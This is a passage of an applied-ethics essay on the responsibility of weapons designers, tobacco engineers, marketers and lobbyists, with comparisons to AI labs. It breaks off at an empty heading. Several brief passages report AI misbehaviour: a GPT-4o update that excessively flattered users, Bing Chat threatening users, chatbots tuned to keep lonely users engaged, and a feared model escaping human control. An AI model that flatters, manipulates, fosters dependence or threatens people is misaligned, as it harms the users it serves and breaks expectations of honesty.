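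Forge defends the fourth premise with the example of missile defence. A country can use it to survive a first strike, but an aggressor can also use it to shoot down whatever its victim fires back. Similarly, precision bombs can help a pilot hit a bridge and spare the hospital next to it, or hit the hospital deliberately.

Forge's opposition to weapons research has hardened over time. *The Morality of weapons research* (Forge, 2004) allowed exceptions if there was strong assurance that people would use the results only as a just means in a just cause. In 2007 he still accepted weapons research when a country faced an immediate threat of aggression. He suggested that researchers form a collective, license their designs to the state until the threat passed, and then have the remaining weapons destroyed. By 2019 he was arguing in a book that weapons research is both wrong and unjustifiable, without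 assuming that war is always wrong. His moral principle changed less than his conclusion. He had always wanted an assurance about future use, but he came to believe that no designer could have one.

He is less clear about what a designer is responsible for once the weapon exists. He says that Mauser is not responsible for the massacres, because designers are responsible for particular killings only if they had reason to expect their weapon to be used in that conflict. Later in the same exchange, he says that Kalashnikov shares responsibility for the use of his rifle in East Germany in 1953, which Kalashnikov could not have foreseen when he began work in 1941. The first position is more plausible and closer to Heather Douglas's rule that scientists are responsible for what a reasonable colleague could have foreseen.

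### Defence, deterrence and dual-use research

National defence is the hardest case for Forge. Soviet workers could build the T-34 only because somebody had already designed it. If they were right to build it, then on his view a country may justly use a weapon that nobody could justly have designed. This is consistent, because people sometimes make good use of the results of a wrong. But a country whose engineers all followed his advice would be at the mercy of one whose engineers did not. Forge replies that if everyone agreed to stop, there would be no such weapons. That is true, but an individual engineer can't make that choice for everyone.

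Forge also sets a stricter test than his own principle requires. His principle is that a weapon must prevent at least as much harm as it causes, but he rejects weapons research because a designer cannot be sure that *every* use will be justified. Radar, which Forge counts as weapons research, could have many unjustified uses and still prevent more harm than it caused. Forge could answer that designers can't estimate the total harm caused and prevented either. That is a serious problem for the designer of a rifle that armies may use for a century, but less so for someone building air defences that a city needs next month.

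A weapon deters only if it can do harm, so deterrence is a derivative purpose. Forge points out that the United States refitted cruise missiles meant to deter the Soviet bloc and fired them in the Gulf Wars. This shows that a deterrent can outlive its original purpose, but not that the missiles did more harm than good. To judge that, one would also need to know how many people would have died in any European war they prevented, and nobody does. Forge puts the burden of proof on the designer, and much of his conclusion follows from that choice.

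Dual-use research can serve both good and bad ends, and almost any research qualifies if a mere possibility of misuse is enough. In *A note on the definition of “dual use”*, Forge (2010) proposes considering whether people actually have the capacity and the willingness to misuse the work. By that test, a chemist who finds a cheaper way to make an ink ingredient would bear little responsibility for its misuse, even if the ingredient can also be used to make mustard gas. She would bear more if she learned that an army at war was buying it by the ton.

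Jai Galliott, a defence ethicist who has worked for armed forces, argues against Forge that people with the skill to make weapons safer have a duty to do so, because otherwise a less reputable manufacturer will do the work. He asks why engineers should not build weapons that recognise the Red Cross symbol and call off an attack, or that store the locations of schools and hospitals. Forge believes that people are not to blame for failing to prevent harm, so an engineer who refuses to build such safeguards does nothing wrong. Many people will find it hard to accept that an engineer is responsible for the harm her weapon does but not for the harm that follows if she refuses to make it.

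Galliott also objects that Forge's reasoning would condemn car designers, because cars kill people too. Forge has a good reply, which is that cars are not designed to kill. Galliott's stronger objection is that Forge's approach is all-or-nothing, although large teams design modern weapons and their members contribute very different amounts. Forge answers that blame comes in degrees even if responsibility does not. But then a ban on all weapons research is little help in deciding how much to blame the person who designed the trigger.

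In a 2021 review of Forge's 2019 book, the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus thought Forge had shown that weapons research poses a formidable challenge for practical ethics, but that how to deal with it remained to be seen. That seems about right, because Forge gives good reasons to think weapons designers need a justification but weaker reasons to think they can never have one.

### How engineers controlled nicotine

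Cigarettes kill far more people than rifles do, but killing is not their primary purpose. Although cancer is a side effect of burning tobacco, the companies delivered nicotine intentionally.

Engineers could adjust how much nicotine a smoker received by changing the tobacco blend, the paper and the filter. They could also add ammonia compounds, which made the smoke less harsh and turned more of the nicotine into a form the body absorbs quickly. Judge Kessler concluded in 2006 that the companies did this to keep people addicted and that they had falsely denied it. She ordered them to publish corrections on five topics. Public Citizen quotes one of these topics as the companies' "manipulation of cigarette design and composition to ensure optimum nicotine delivery".

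The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reached a similar view in the 1990s. David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, testified in *Written Direct Testimony* (2004) that the agency had classed nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices for delivering it.

"Light" cigarettes depended on a weakness in the official test. From 1967, a machine smoked each brand the same way, taking a 35-millilitre puff once a minute. Engineers put tiny holes around the filter so that each puff drew in fresh air, which diluted the smoke and lowered the machine's tar and nicotine readings. Smokers still wanted their usual dose of nicotine, so they compensated, as researchers call it, by taking bigger or more frequent puffs, often without noticing, and in some cases by covering the holes with their lips or fingers.

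If air from the holes makes up half of each puff, the machine draws 17.5 millilitres of smoke per puff. A smoker who takes 50-millilitre puffs and covers half the holes, so that air makes up only a quarter of each puff, gets 37.5 millilitres of smoke. That is more than the 35 millilitres the machine would draw from a cigarette with no holes.

Judge Kessler found that low-tar and light cigarettes brought no significant health benefit and that the companies had deceived smokers about this. The companies knew about compensation from their own research. An engineer who put holes in a filter in the hope of reducing tar did nothing wrong at first. Once he learned that smokers compensated, he knew the machine reading was misleading and had much less excuse for designing the next cigarette to score well on the test.

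An engineer might also have raised the ratio of nicotine to tar to protect smokers' lungs. In 1976 Michael Russell, a British psychiatrist, suggested that manufacturers reduce tar but keep nicotine at a moderate level, because smokers who got enough nicotine would inhale less smoke. Judge Kessler's findings make it hard for the companies to claim this motive, but a particular engineer could have had it.

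### What William Farone told the court

William Farone, director of applied research at Philip Morris from 1976 to 1984, testified in 2004 that he had spent about 80% of his time looking for ways to reduce the health risks of smoking, according to California Healthline's *Former Philip Morris Employee Testifies in DOJ Case*. Washington Post Magazine's *Reengineering the Cigarette* (1999) reported that he believed the research needed to make cigarettes considerably safer already existed, and that he had done much of it. He hoped that rising health standards and competition for customers would make cigarettes steadily less dangerous.

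He told Judge Kessler that the companies had prevented this competition by agreeing not to advertise any cigarette as safer than the others. He also thought they should have removed more of the suspected carcinogens, some of which they had known about since the 1950s. In a separate California lawsuit he testified that Philip Morris had secretly run studies of smoking and intended to keep the results from litigants and the government.

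Dan Webb, a lawyer for Philip Morris, offered another explanation for the silence about safety, which was that the companies feared health claims would lead the FDA to regulate them. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial Proceedings* (2004), Farone agrees that he took part in such conversations at Philip Morris, but maintains that the agreement between the companies was a separate matter. Webb also cited Premier, a product that heated tobacco without burning it. R.J. Reynolds spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it, by Webb's account, and withdrew it in 1989 after smokers disliked it and health groups asked the FDA to treat it as a drug.

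Webb had a point, because a company that makes a safer cigarette cannot easily sell it without saying that it is safer. But fear of regulation only explains the companies' conduct and does not excuse it. Convenience Store News' *Scientist Claims Cigarette Makers Avoided Safer Smokes* also reported Farone's concession that the companies had successfully lowered tar and nicotine and sold the resulting cigarettes. That concession is less significant than it seems, because smokers tend to compensate for lower nicotine by inhaling more deeply or smoking more.

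Farone deserves fairly little blame, because he worked on reducing a side effect and managers decided which results were used in products. But he worked for eight years for a company that sold ordinary cigarettes throughout, so his defence depends partly on how realistic his hopes were.

### Side effects, functions and dependence

These cases suggest three ways in which a design can do harm, and each leaves the engineer with something different to justify.

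| How the design harms | Older example | AI example | What the engineer must justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a side effect | Carbon dioxide from a car engine | A general model that helps a hacker | Running the risk, and not reducing it further |
| By its function | A rifle | Software that picks targets for an air force | The harm itself, usually as defence |
| By deepening dependence | Tuning nicotine delivery | A chatbot trained to keep lonely users talking | Working against the customer's own interests |

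A design's side effects can do far more harm than another design does by working as intended. Thomas Midgley's leaded petrol was meant to stop engines knocking, but the lead it put into the air harmed people for decades. Midgley would not be to blame under Forge's test of primary purpose, which shows that it can't be the only test. An engineer who ignores evidence about a side effect may be reckless even if the design's purpose is innocent.

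A design that deepens dependence is in one respect harder to defend than a weapon. A rifle can protect somebody, depending on events that its designer cannot predict. An engineer who makes a cigarette harder to give up can predict the result, because the design harms the customer whenever it works as intended. Dependence also weakens the industry's claim that smokers chose the risk, since most people who want to stop find it very hard.

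### General capability and features that hold attention

Most capabilities engineers at AI labs work on general abilities such as reasoning, coding and following instructions. Like a lorry, a model with these abilities is not made primarily to kill people, so Forge's argument does not directly apply. If a model escaped human control and killed everyone, which is the harm Geoffrey Miller fears most, that would be a side effect that nobody at the lab wanted. Capabilities staff therefore have to answer the charge of recklessness, which depends on how likely the catastrophe is and what they did to prevent it.

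The comparison with nicotine applies to engineers who train models to hold users' attention. A lab can measure how long people talk to a chatbot or how often they return, and then reward the model for increasing either number. That can make the chatbot more useful, since people also return to a good dictionary. The chatbot becomes more like nicotine when users return because they feel unable to stop, or when it discourages a lonely person from seeing friends.

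A tobacco engineer had to decide to raise the nicotine, but an AI engineer can make a product manipulative without intending to, by choosing a measure of user satisfaction that looks harmless. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. The company found the fault within days and explained it publicly, which the cigarette companies never did with nicotine. An engineer who used the same signal again without checking for flattery would have less excuse.

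American juries have begun to consider such designs on social media. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. Her lawyers attacked features such as endless scrolling and autoplaying videos. The judge told jurors not to hold the companies liable for what other users had posted, so the case was about design and the failure to warn. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Both companies said they would appeal.

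The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million. It found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about safety and endangering children on its platforms. That verdict concerned deception and child exploitation more than addictive design.

The Los Angeles verdict shows that a jury can hold a company liable for a feature that keeps people using a product, even when much of what they see there is harmless. A lab that trained a chatbot to maximise children's time with it could expect a similar lawsuit. But the verdict concerned one woman and does not bind other juries. It does not establish that social media is as addictive as nicotine, and scientists still disagree about how much harm social media does to the average teenager. The jury also did not decide whether any individual engineer deserved blame.

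### When labs sell to armed forces

When a lab sells to an army, its engineers may literally be supplying an arms industry. In 2025 the US defence department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early in 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its model, Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

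The department replied that it did not want to do either, but that a contractor could not dictate how the armed forces used what they bought. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

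Anthropic's position was much closer to Galliott's than to Forge's. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that fully autonomous weapons might be critical to national defence but that current models were too unreliable for them, and he offered to help improve reliability. The company also had no objection to much other military work.

But the restrictions resemble Forge's 2007 proposal that weapons researchers license their work and keep control of its use. Forge admitted that people might call his idea utopian, and the dispute supports that criticism. The customer was powerful enough to punish the supplier, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. OpenAI said that its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics hardware team, resigned anyway, saying that such limits had deserved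 more deliberation. An engineer who resigns gives up any influence over the product but stops contributing to uses she thinks are wrong.

In the war in Gaza, the question of engineers' responsibility concerns uses that have already happened. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine anonymously that people often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, although the army knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to verify each target independently.

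If the officers' account is right, Lavender's engineers are hard to excuse. They would have built software to help choose whom to kill in a war already under way, so they could not say that a stranger misused their design decades later. Even Galliott and Forge agree that a designer keeps some responsibility when an autonomous weapon kills innocent people. Galliott's reason is that designers know the programming may be imperfect. Lavender, as the officers described it, left the final decision to a person, but a 20-second review is a weak safeguard.

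The engineers could reply that commanders deserve more of the blame, because commanders decided how many errors to accept, how long to spend checking and how many civilian deaths to allow. That is persuasive, but an engineer who knew how the army was using the output still deserves some blame. The engineers could also say, as Galliott does, that better software can spare civilians by identifying protected sites or flagging doubtful targets. But that would justify building those safeguards, not a system that mainly produced targets faster than people could check them.

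Engineers who build general-purpose tools are further from the killing. Ibtihal Aboussad, a Microsoft software engineer who worked on AI, interrupted the company's fiftieth-anniversary event in April 2025 to protest against its work for the Israeli military. She told colleagues she would not have joined her team if she had known her speech transcription work might help spy on Palestinians. Microsoft fired her. In May the company said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target people in Gaza, but admitted it could not see what customers did on their own servers. In September it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's computers.

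Transcription software has many innocent uses, and Aboussad had no reason to expect this use when she wrote her code. Her responsibility began when she had good evidence of it, which is also when she protested.

### Where generality stops being a defence

Forge's argument therefore doesn't apply to most AI engineers, because they build general-purpose models, which don't satisfy its first premise. It applies more when they adapt a general model for a particular military customer. An engineer who trains a model to rank targets from drone footage is making part of a weapon, even if the model also has civilian uses. Forge's definition of weapons research includes the software that armies need to use their weapons, so the model counts even though it doesn't fire anything.

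Forge's account of dual use also limits the defence. Suppose a lab's tests show that a model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, and the lab knows that some users would try. The model's primary purpose is still innocent, but the misuse is no longer a mere possibility, so engineers who release it without safeguards can't defend themselves by comparing it to a lorry.

How the lab releases the model also matters. A lab that keeps a model on its own computers can still cut off a customer. If a lab publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone with enough computing power can copy them, remove the safeguards and use the result for years. The engineers who built that model have given up control as completely as Kalashnikov did, so they have to consider before release what the worst users will do with it.

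## Marketers and lobbyists: deception and protected advocacy

Marketers decide to call a cigarette "light" after an engineer has put air holes in its filter. Lobbyists talk to governments, usually to stop a tax or a rule that would hurt sales. Critics of tobacco and oil companies often condemn both groups together as people paid to mislead. But under US law, a company that lies to customers to get their money may be liable for fraud, while a company that presses politicians for a favourable law has strong protection, sometimes even if it lies to them.

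### Why lobbying has special protection

The protection comes from a dispute between railways and lorry firms. In the 1950s a group of eastern railways hired a public relations firm to turn the public and politicians against long-distance trucking, and the firm spread its material through groups that looked independent. The lorry firms sued under the Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolies and cartels, and lost in the Supreme Court in 1961. *The exceptions to the immunity* quotes the Court's later comment that the railways had "deliberately deceived the public and public officials". The Court called such deception reprehensible but held that it did not matter under the Sherman Act.

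Lawyers call this rule the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after the railroad case and a 1965 case about a miners' union. *Antitrust Immunity, the First Amendment and Settlements* (2000) connects it with the constitutional right "to petition the Government for a redress of grievances". Officials need to hear from the people their decisions will affect, and those people might keep quiet if a rival could sue them for speaking.

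The doctrine can protect conduct that would otherwise be illegal. After the cigarette companies settled the American states' lawsuits in 1998, wholesalers accused them of using the settlement to form a cartel and raise prices. According to the American Antitrust Institute, the Third Circuit agreed in *A.D. Bedell Wholesale Co., Inc. v. Philip Morris Inc* (2001) that the wholesalers had properly alleged an antitrust violation. The companies still won because the court treated their dealings with government over the settlement as petitioning.

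But the protection weakens when officials have to rely on the facts a company gives them. The Supreme Court does not extend it to misrepresentations in court. Muris, writing for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *In the Matter of Union Oil Company of California*, refused to extend it to an oil company that had allegedly lied to regulators, who then set standards that gave the company power over the market. The distinction seems sensible, since a politician in a public debate will usually hear from the other side, while a regulator setting a technical standard may have nobody else to ask.

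### What the cigarette companies told smokers

In December 1953 American researchers reported that painting cigarette tar on the backs of mice caused tumours. The heads of the big cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York that month and asked Hill and Knowlton, a large public relations firm, for help. Its founder, John Hill, encouraged them to sponsor their own research instead of just attacking the scientists. On 4 January 1954 more than 400 newspapers carried the resulting advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers".

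In the Frank Statement, the companies accepted an interest in people's health as "a basic responsibility, paramount to every other consideration in our business". They said they believed their products were not harmful, promised to cooperate closely with the people who protect public health, and announced the research committee that later became the Council for Tobacco Research.

An executive could still have sincerely believed in early 1954 that cigarettes were harmless, so the promises are a better ground for blame. A promise deceives people if its maker does not mean to keep it. In Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), the companies argued that the promises had not been false when they made them and that the council had fulfilled them over the following decades. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Post-Trial Brief of the United States of America* called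 the independence of the council's research a myth. The companies may have been right about what some of the signatories intended in 1954. Their claim to have kept the promises is much harder to accept, because their lawyers were choosing research projects for use in court.

Hill and Knowlton designed the strategy as well as supplying the words, so it had what Lepora and Goodin call a planning role. It kept working for the industry for several years after the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. A junior copywriter who polished the advertisement in January 1954 had much less reason to be suspicious than a partner who was still on the account in 1965.

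The advertising of "light" cigarettes is easier to judge, because by then the companies knew that smokers compensated for the lower tar readings. Judge Kessler found that they had still run huge campaigns to present light brands as less harmful. They took the case to the federal appeals court in Washington, and the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009) deals with several of their defences:

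- They said the FTC had approved the labels. The court replied that the FTC had allowed only factual statements of how much tar and nicotine the testing machine measured.
- They said "light" was just a verbal version of those measurements and therefore true. But some light cigarettes had more tar than other brands' regular ones, and some had the same official tar rating as the regular version of their own brand.
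- They compared light cigarettes to low-fat cookies, since everyone knows that eating more of them means eating more fat. The court pointed out that smokers compensate largely without noticing, and may do so without smoking any more cigarettes.

The court added that even a true statement can be fraudulent if the speaker means it to mislead. This matters for marketers because they rarely need to say anything false. Cigarette makers printed "light" on packets without stating that the cigarettes were safer, but many smokers assumed they were.

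The companies also repeated their claim that everybody already knew about the dangers, this time to argue that nobody would have believed their denials. The judges answered that the test was whether a reasonable buyer would think the subject important, which a buyer obviously would. The claim is also a poor moral defence, because at best it shows that some of the people who heard the lie didn't believe it.

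The judgment is not a verdict on individual marketers or individual scientists. When R.J. Reynolds (2010) asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, it complained that nobody had found any individual who said something they believed to be false. The government had argued at trial that employees of every defendant intended to defraud, and that a company knows whatever its employees collectively know. The Court declined to hear the case.

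It makes sense to attribute employees' combined knowledge to their company, but it is dangerous to attribute it to each employee. Suppose a scientist knows that smokers of low-tar cigarettes compensate by inhaling more deeply, and a copywriter who doesn't know this writes a slogan that implies the cigarettes are safer. Their company may deceive the public even though neither of them has lied. The copywriter is at most negligent, unless he avoided finding out. A manager who read the research and approved the slogan deserves far more blame than either of them.

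### When an advertisement leads to liability

Judge Kessler found that the tobacco companies' fraud had seven parts. Six were false claims or denials, and the seventh was suppressing information. Selling cigarettes was not one of the seven, and she also rejected the government's claim that the companies had deliberately kept safer designs off the market. American courts have often found it easier to hold a company liable for what it says about a dangerous product than for selling it.

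In December 2012 a 20-year-old man murdered 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut with a Bushmaster rifle that his mother had bought legally. The families of nine of those killed sued Remington, the rifle's manufacturer. In 2019 the Connecticut Supreme Court rejected their argument that it was negligent to sell such a rifle to civilians at all. But it ruled four to three that they could sue over the advertising under the state's unfair trade practices law, because the gun makers' immunity statute has an exception for companies that knowingly break marketing laws.

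Bushmaster told buyers in one advertisement to consider their "man card" reissued, and in others presented the rifle as a weapon of combat. The families argued that this promoted illegal violence to young men. In 2022 Remington's insurers agreed to pay the families $73 million, so no jury decided whether the advertisements had influenced the killer. Such influence would have been hard to prove, especially because he had not bought the rifle himself.

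The marketing claim also accused Remington of its own wrongdoing. The families had to show only that it had advertised unlawfully and that this had contributed to the deaths, not that it was an accomplice to murder. The designer of a general-purpose tool can say that a customer thought of an illegal use independently, but a marketer who presents a product as suited to that use cannot easily say so.

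Oil companies' advertisements are harder to classify. From the 1970s Mobil regularly bought space opposite the *New York Times* editorials for advertorials, which read like opinion columns. In 2017 Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes compared these with internal documents and scientific papers from Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil. Of the texts that took a position on whether people were warming the planet, about 80% of the internal documents and a similar share of the scientific papers acknowledged that they were. Only 12% of the advertorials did so, and 81% expressed doubt.

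ExxonMobil accused Supran and Oreskes of using evidence selectively. One criticism has some merit. Exxon did most of the early climate research, Mobil bought most of the early advertorials, and the companies did not merge until 1999, so a Mobil copywriter in 1997 may not have known what Exxon's scientists had found in 1982. The merged company cannot use that defence for the advertisements it bought in 2000, which still described climate science as unsettled.

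A fossil fuel company can describe an advertorial about climate policy as a contribution to public debate, because it doesn't ask anyone to buy petrol. Critics can describe the same advertorial as marketing that kept people buying fossil fuels by making the fuels seem less dangerous. Much of the current litigation depends on which description a court accepts.

### Lawrence Torcello on paying for misinformation

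Lawrence Torcello, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, argued in *The Conversation* in 2014 that funding climate misinformation can be criminally negligent. He began with the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed more than 300 people. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing, in its view, to tell residents clearly about the danger.

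Torcello thought it wrong to punish scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. But he asked readers to imagine that people with a financial interest in inaction had funded an organised campaign to discredit seismology, and that a city had therefore made no preparations. He suggested that many of us would hold the funders criminally responsible for the deaths. He believed the funders of organised climate denial were doing much the same thing, since delay makes the eventual harm worse.

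One objection is that his proposal would punish speech. Governments might use it against anyone who challenged official science, and even the fear of prosecution could silence honest dissenters. Torcello replied that people should remain free to voice unpopular beliefs, and that his concern was with those who fund a strategic campaign to stop the public from understanding the evidence. Some critics nonetheless accused him of wanting to jail scientists who disagreed with the consensus, which he had not proposed.

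His distinction helps, but "negligence" is an odd choice of crime. Someone who pays for a campaign he knows to be false is worse than negligent, and fraud law may already cover him if the campaign is aimed at customers. A negligence standard would newly put at risk the person who sincerely believes the campaign, whom free-speech law exists to protect. In the US, public officials generally can't win a defamation suit unless the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. It would be strange for criminal law to demand more care than that from someone who is wrong about the climate.

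The L'Aquila comparison is also weak because an appeals court acquitted the six scientists later in 2014. But Torcello's moral argument is persuasive, even if his proposal would make a risky criminal law. A donor who funds doubt about a serious danger without checking whether the doubt is reasonable can be blameworthy, even though the state should not punish him.

### The Tobacco Institute and the Global Climate Coalition

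The cigarette companies founded the Tobacco Institute in 1958 as their trade association in Washington. It lobbied against taxes, smoking bans and stronger warnings, and it also addressed the public through press releases and advertisements. A 1982 press release cited testimony that compared people's attachment to smoking with their attachment to tennis, jogging and hamburgers. The Institute also ran advertisements claiming that a 1981 study linking second-hand smoke with lung cancer contained a statistical error. According to industry consultants mentioned by the D.C. Circuit, the Institute knew that the study was correct.

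The companies argued that much of this was petitioning and that the Noerr-Pennington doctrine protected it. Judge Kessler partly agreed, and her 2006 judgment left out six alleged acts of fraud, all testimony to Congress, while relying on the many others. On appeal the companies tried to extend the protection, but the appeals court held that it does not cover deliberate falsehoods and that the remaining statements were meant to defraud consumers. It did not decide whether Kessler had been right to exclude the testimony. As a result, if an industry spokesman had given the same false answer to Congress and to the newspapers, only the answer to the newspapers would have counted against his employer.

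In the 1990s the Global Climate Coalition, whose members included oil, coal and car companies, campaigned against mandatory cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. In 1995 its scientific advisers wrote in a draft paper that the basic science of the greenhouse effect was well established and could not be denied. In another section they called the main sceptical theories unconvincing, but the coalition left that section out of the final version, as the *New York Times* reported in 2009. The coalition continued to stress in public how little scientists understood.

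A lobbyist for the coalition could have opposed the Kyoto climate treaty honestly by pointing out that it required no cuts from China or India. A senator might reasonably have worried about that while accepting everything in the draft paper. A second lobbyist who had read the draft and told the senator that nobody knew whether emissions caused warming would have been deceiving him. Both lobbyists would have been asking for the same vote, and the law might have protected both.

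Some lobbying misleads nobody directly but still serves a deceptive plan. Guest (2026), in *We've been here before!*, quotes research by Annamaria Baba and colleagues on a ten-year "sound science" campaign that Philip Morris began in the 1990s to create controversy over evidence that environmental toxins cause disease. The tobacco industry later promoted the same idea through laws on the quality of scientific data and access to it. Few people would object to better data, and a congressional aide who supported such a law for its own sake did nothing wrong. But a lobbyist who knew that the industry wanted the law in order to undermine research on smoking shared in that purpose, even if every argument he made for it was sound.

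### Whether legal protection reduces blame

Protection under Noerr-Pennington is a poor guide to whether a lobbyist has behaved well. The Supreme Court called the railroads' deception reprehensible but refused to punish it under antitrust law. Legislators protect political speech broadly because they don't trust courts or prosecutors to separate lies from mistakes. That distrust is a reason to limit the power of courts, but it doesn't make lying to a senator more honest than lying to a smoker.

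Still, the reasons for protecting lobbying also count in the honest lobbyist's favor. Democracies benefit when companies can explain how a proposed law would affect them, and legislators expect a trade association to be partisan. A smoker who sees an advertisement, by contrast, has no staff to check it and may hear from nobody on the other side. Making the best honest case to a legislator is therefore usually less objectionable than making a one-sided case to customers about their health.

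The ordering can reverse when the lobbyist deceives. Misleading one committee may delay a law that would have protected millions of people, so the lobbyist can contribute much more to the harm than someone who wrote a single advertisement. The law then gives more protection to the person who did more damage. The value of free political debate may justify that protection, but it doesn't reduce the lobbyist's blame.

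### The climate deception suits

Since 2017, American states, cities, counties and tribes have sued oil companies, often accusing them of misleading the public about climate change. Counts of the pending suits range from more than two dozen to nearly 60. None had reached trial by September 2026 (Climate Solutions News, *Supreme Court to Open Term With Climate Liability Case*, 2026).

The most important current suit is the one that the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, filed against ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018. Boulder wants the companies to pay part of the cost of fires, floods and drought. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Cert Grant in Climate Case* (2026) lists Boulder's claims, which include nuisance, trespass, unjust enrichment and civil conspiracy. The claims rest on how the companies produced and marketed fossil fuels as well as on misleading advertisements. The Colorado Supreme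 Court let the case proceed in May 2025 by a vote of five to two.

The companies appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court with the Trump administration's support, and the justices heard the case on 5 October 2026. The National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County* explains why the description of the suit matters. Boulder has a fairly strong claim to use Colorado law if it is suing over deception that caused injuries in Colorado, but earlier decisions may leave the matter to federal law if the suit is really about pollution that crosses state and national borders.

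Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, said the suit was not an effort to reduce emissions, but he also said it would make the companies pay for some of the damage their activities inflict, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026). Those statements are somewhat at odds. If the wrong is deception, the companies should pay for the *extra* warming it caused, meaning the warming that would not have happened if they had been honest. Nobody can measure that precisely, and people would have burned a lot of oil anyway. Even liberal justices asked whether damages for deceptive marketing would have the same effect as an order to cut emissions.

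Justice Elena Kagan was more sympathetic to Boulder. According to Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Justices Skeptical of Big Oil Bid* (2026), she compared the case with the suits against tobacco and opioid companies and called it "Chapter 3". Justice Brett Kavanaugh repeatedly said that earlier decisions made interstate pollution a federal matter. Several justices wondered whether the case had reached them too early. CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* notes that Justice Samuel Alito's withdrawal makes a 4–4 tie possible, which would leave the Colorado ruling in place.

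The Boulder decision was still pending on 20 November, when *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026) noted that two federal courts had recently struck down a New York law charging fossil fuel companies for climate damage. That week oil companies were also seeking an immediate appeal of a ruling that let two tribes sue them in Washington State, according to *Oil Giants Fight For Quick Appeal Of Tribal Climate Suit Order* (Riley, 2026). A ruling for Boulder would only let it try to prove that Exxon deceived people.

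In 2023 Multnomah County, Oregon, sued oil and coal companies, their trade association and the consulting firm McKinsey over a heatwave that killed 69 people there in 2021. The county alleges that McKinsey helped its fossil fuel clients deceive the public. If the county proves this, McKinsey's position would resemble that of Hill and Knowlton. But many consultants advise oil companies on ordinary matters such as costs and refinery maintenance, so the county will need to show which advice served the deception.

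### When the company warns about its own product

All of these cases depend on denial. The cigarette companies knew that smoking caused cancer and told smokers that the question was open. The leaders of AI labs, by contrast, have said publicly that their products might cause a catastrophe, while no cigarette company's chief executive gave a comparable warning about cigarettes in 1954.

In a *60 Minutes* interview in November 2025, Dario Amodei contrasted his own openness about AI's dangers with the silence of other industries. He said he talks about the dangers because otherwise the AI industry could end up like the cigarette or opioid companies, where "they knew there were dangers, and they didn't talk about them". He added that those companies had certainly not prevented the dangers. By this standard, a company such as Anthropic owes it to the public both to warn of harm and to prevent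 it.

Some critics think the warnings are a sales technique. A writer in Salon argues that labs flatter themselves when they suggest they could build something able to end humanity, and that such talk attracts investors. The writer notes that Sam Altman warned energy utilities about AI attacks on the electricity grid while offering them OpenAI products that might help, and that Anthropic described the alarming abilities of its Mythos model in a post promoting its security measures.

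Those examples show that a warning can be good for business, but a profitable warning can still be true, as when a smoke alarm company warns about fires. The commercial explanation is also less convincing for people who give something up to issue a warning. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the labs were gambling with people's lives, and he had much less reason to promote a company he was leaving. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, supported Coxon's account and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

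Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist, makes nearly the opposite accusation to *Salon*'s. She argues that AI companies are knowingly misleading the public to sell their products, as tobacco companies did. The tobacco comparison fits better if labs hide harm than if they exaggerate what their models can do, which is familiar puffery whose victims are mostly customers and investors. A lab could do both, by talking about extinction in ten years while saying little about a fault in the product it sells today.

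*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives a plausible example of such silence. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on how its decisions had led to it. Nobody was hurt, so this was far less serious than the tobacco industry's cover-up. But other researchers lost the chance to learn from it, and Microsoft had obvious public relations reasons for keeping quiet.

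The cigarette companies called their statement "frank", so an appearance of candour proves little by itself. The case against them came from comparing their public statements with their internal files, and the same comparison would be the best test for an AI lab. If a lab's internal risk estimates match its chief executive's speeches, it has not deceived the public about the danger, although its candour may then be evidence of recklessness. Its communications staff have a much better defence than the people who sold light cigarettes, provided they describe its current products as honestly as its leaders describe the distant future.

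### Calls for more evidence

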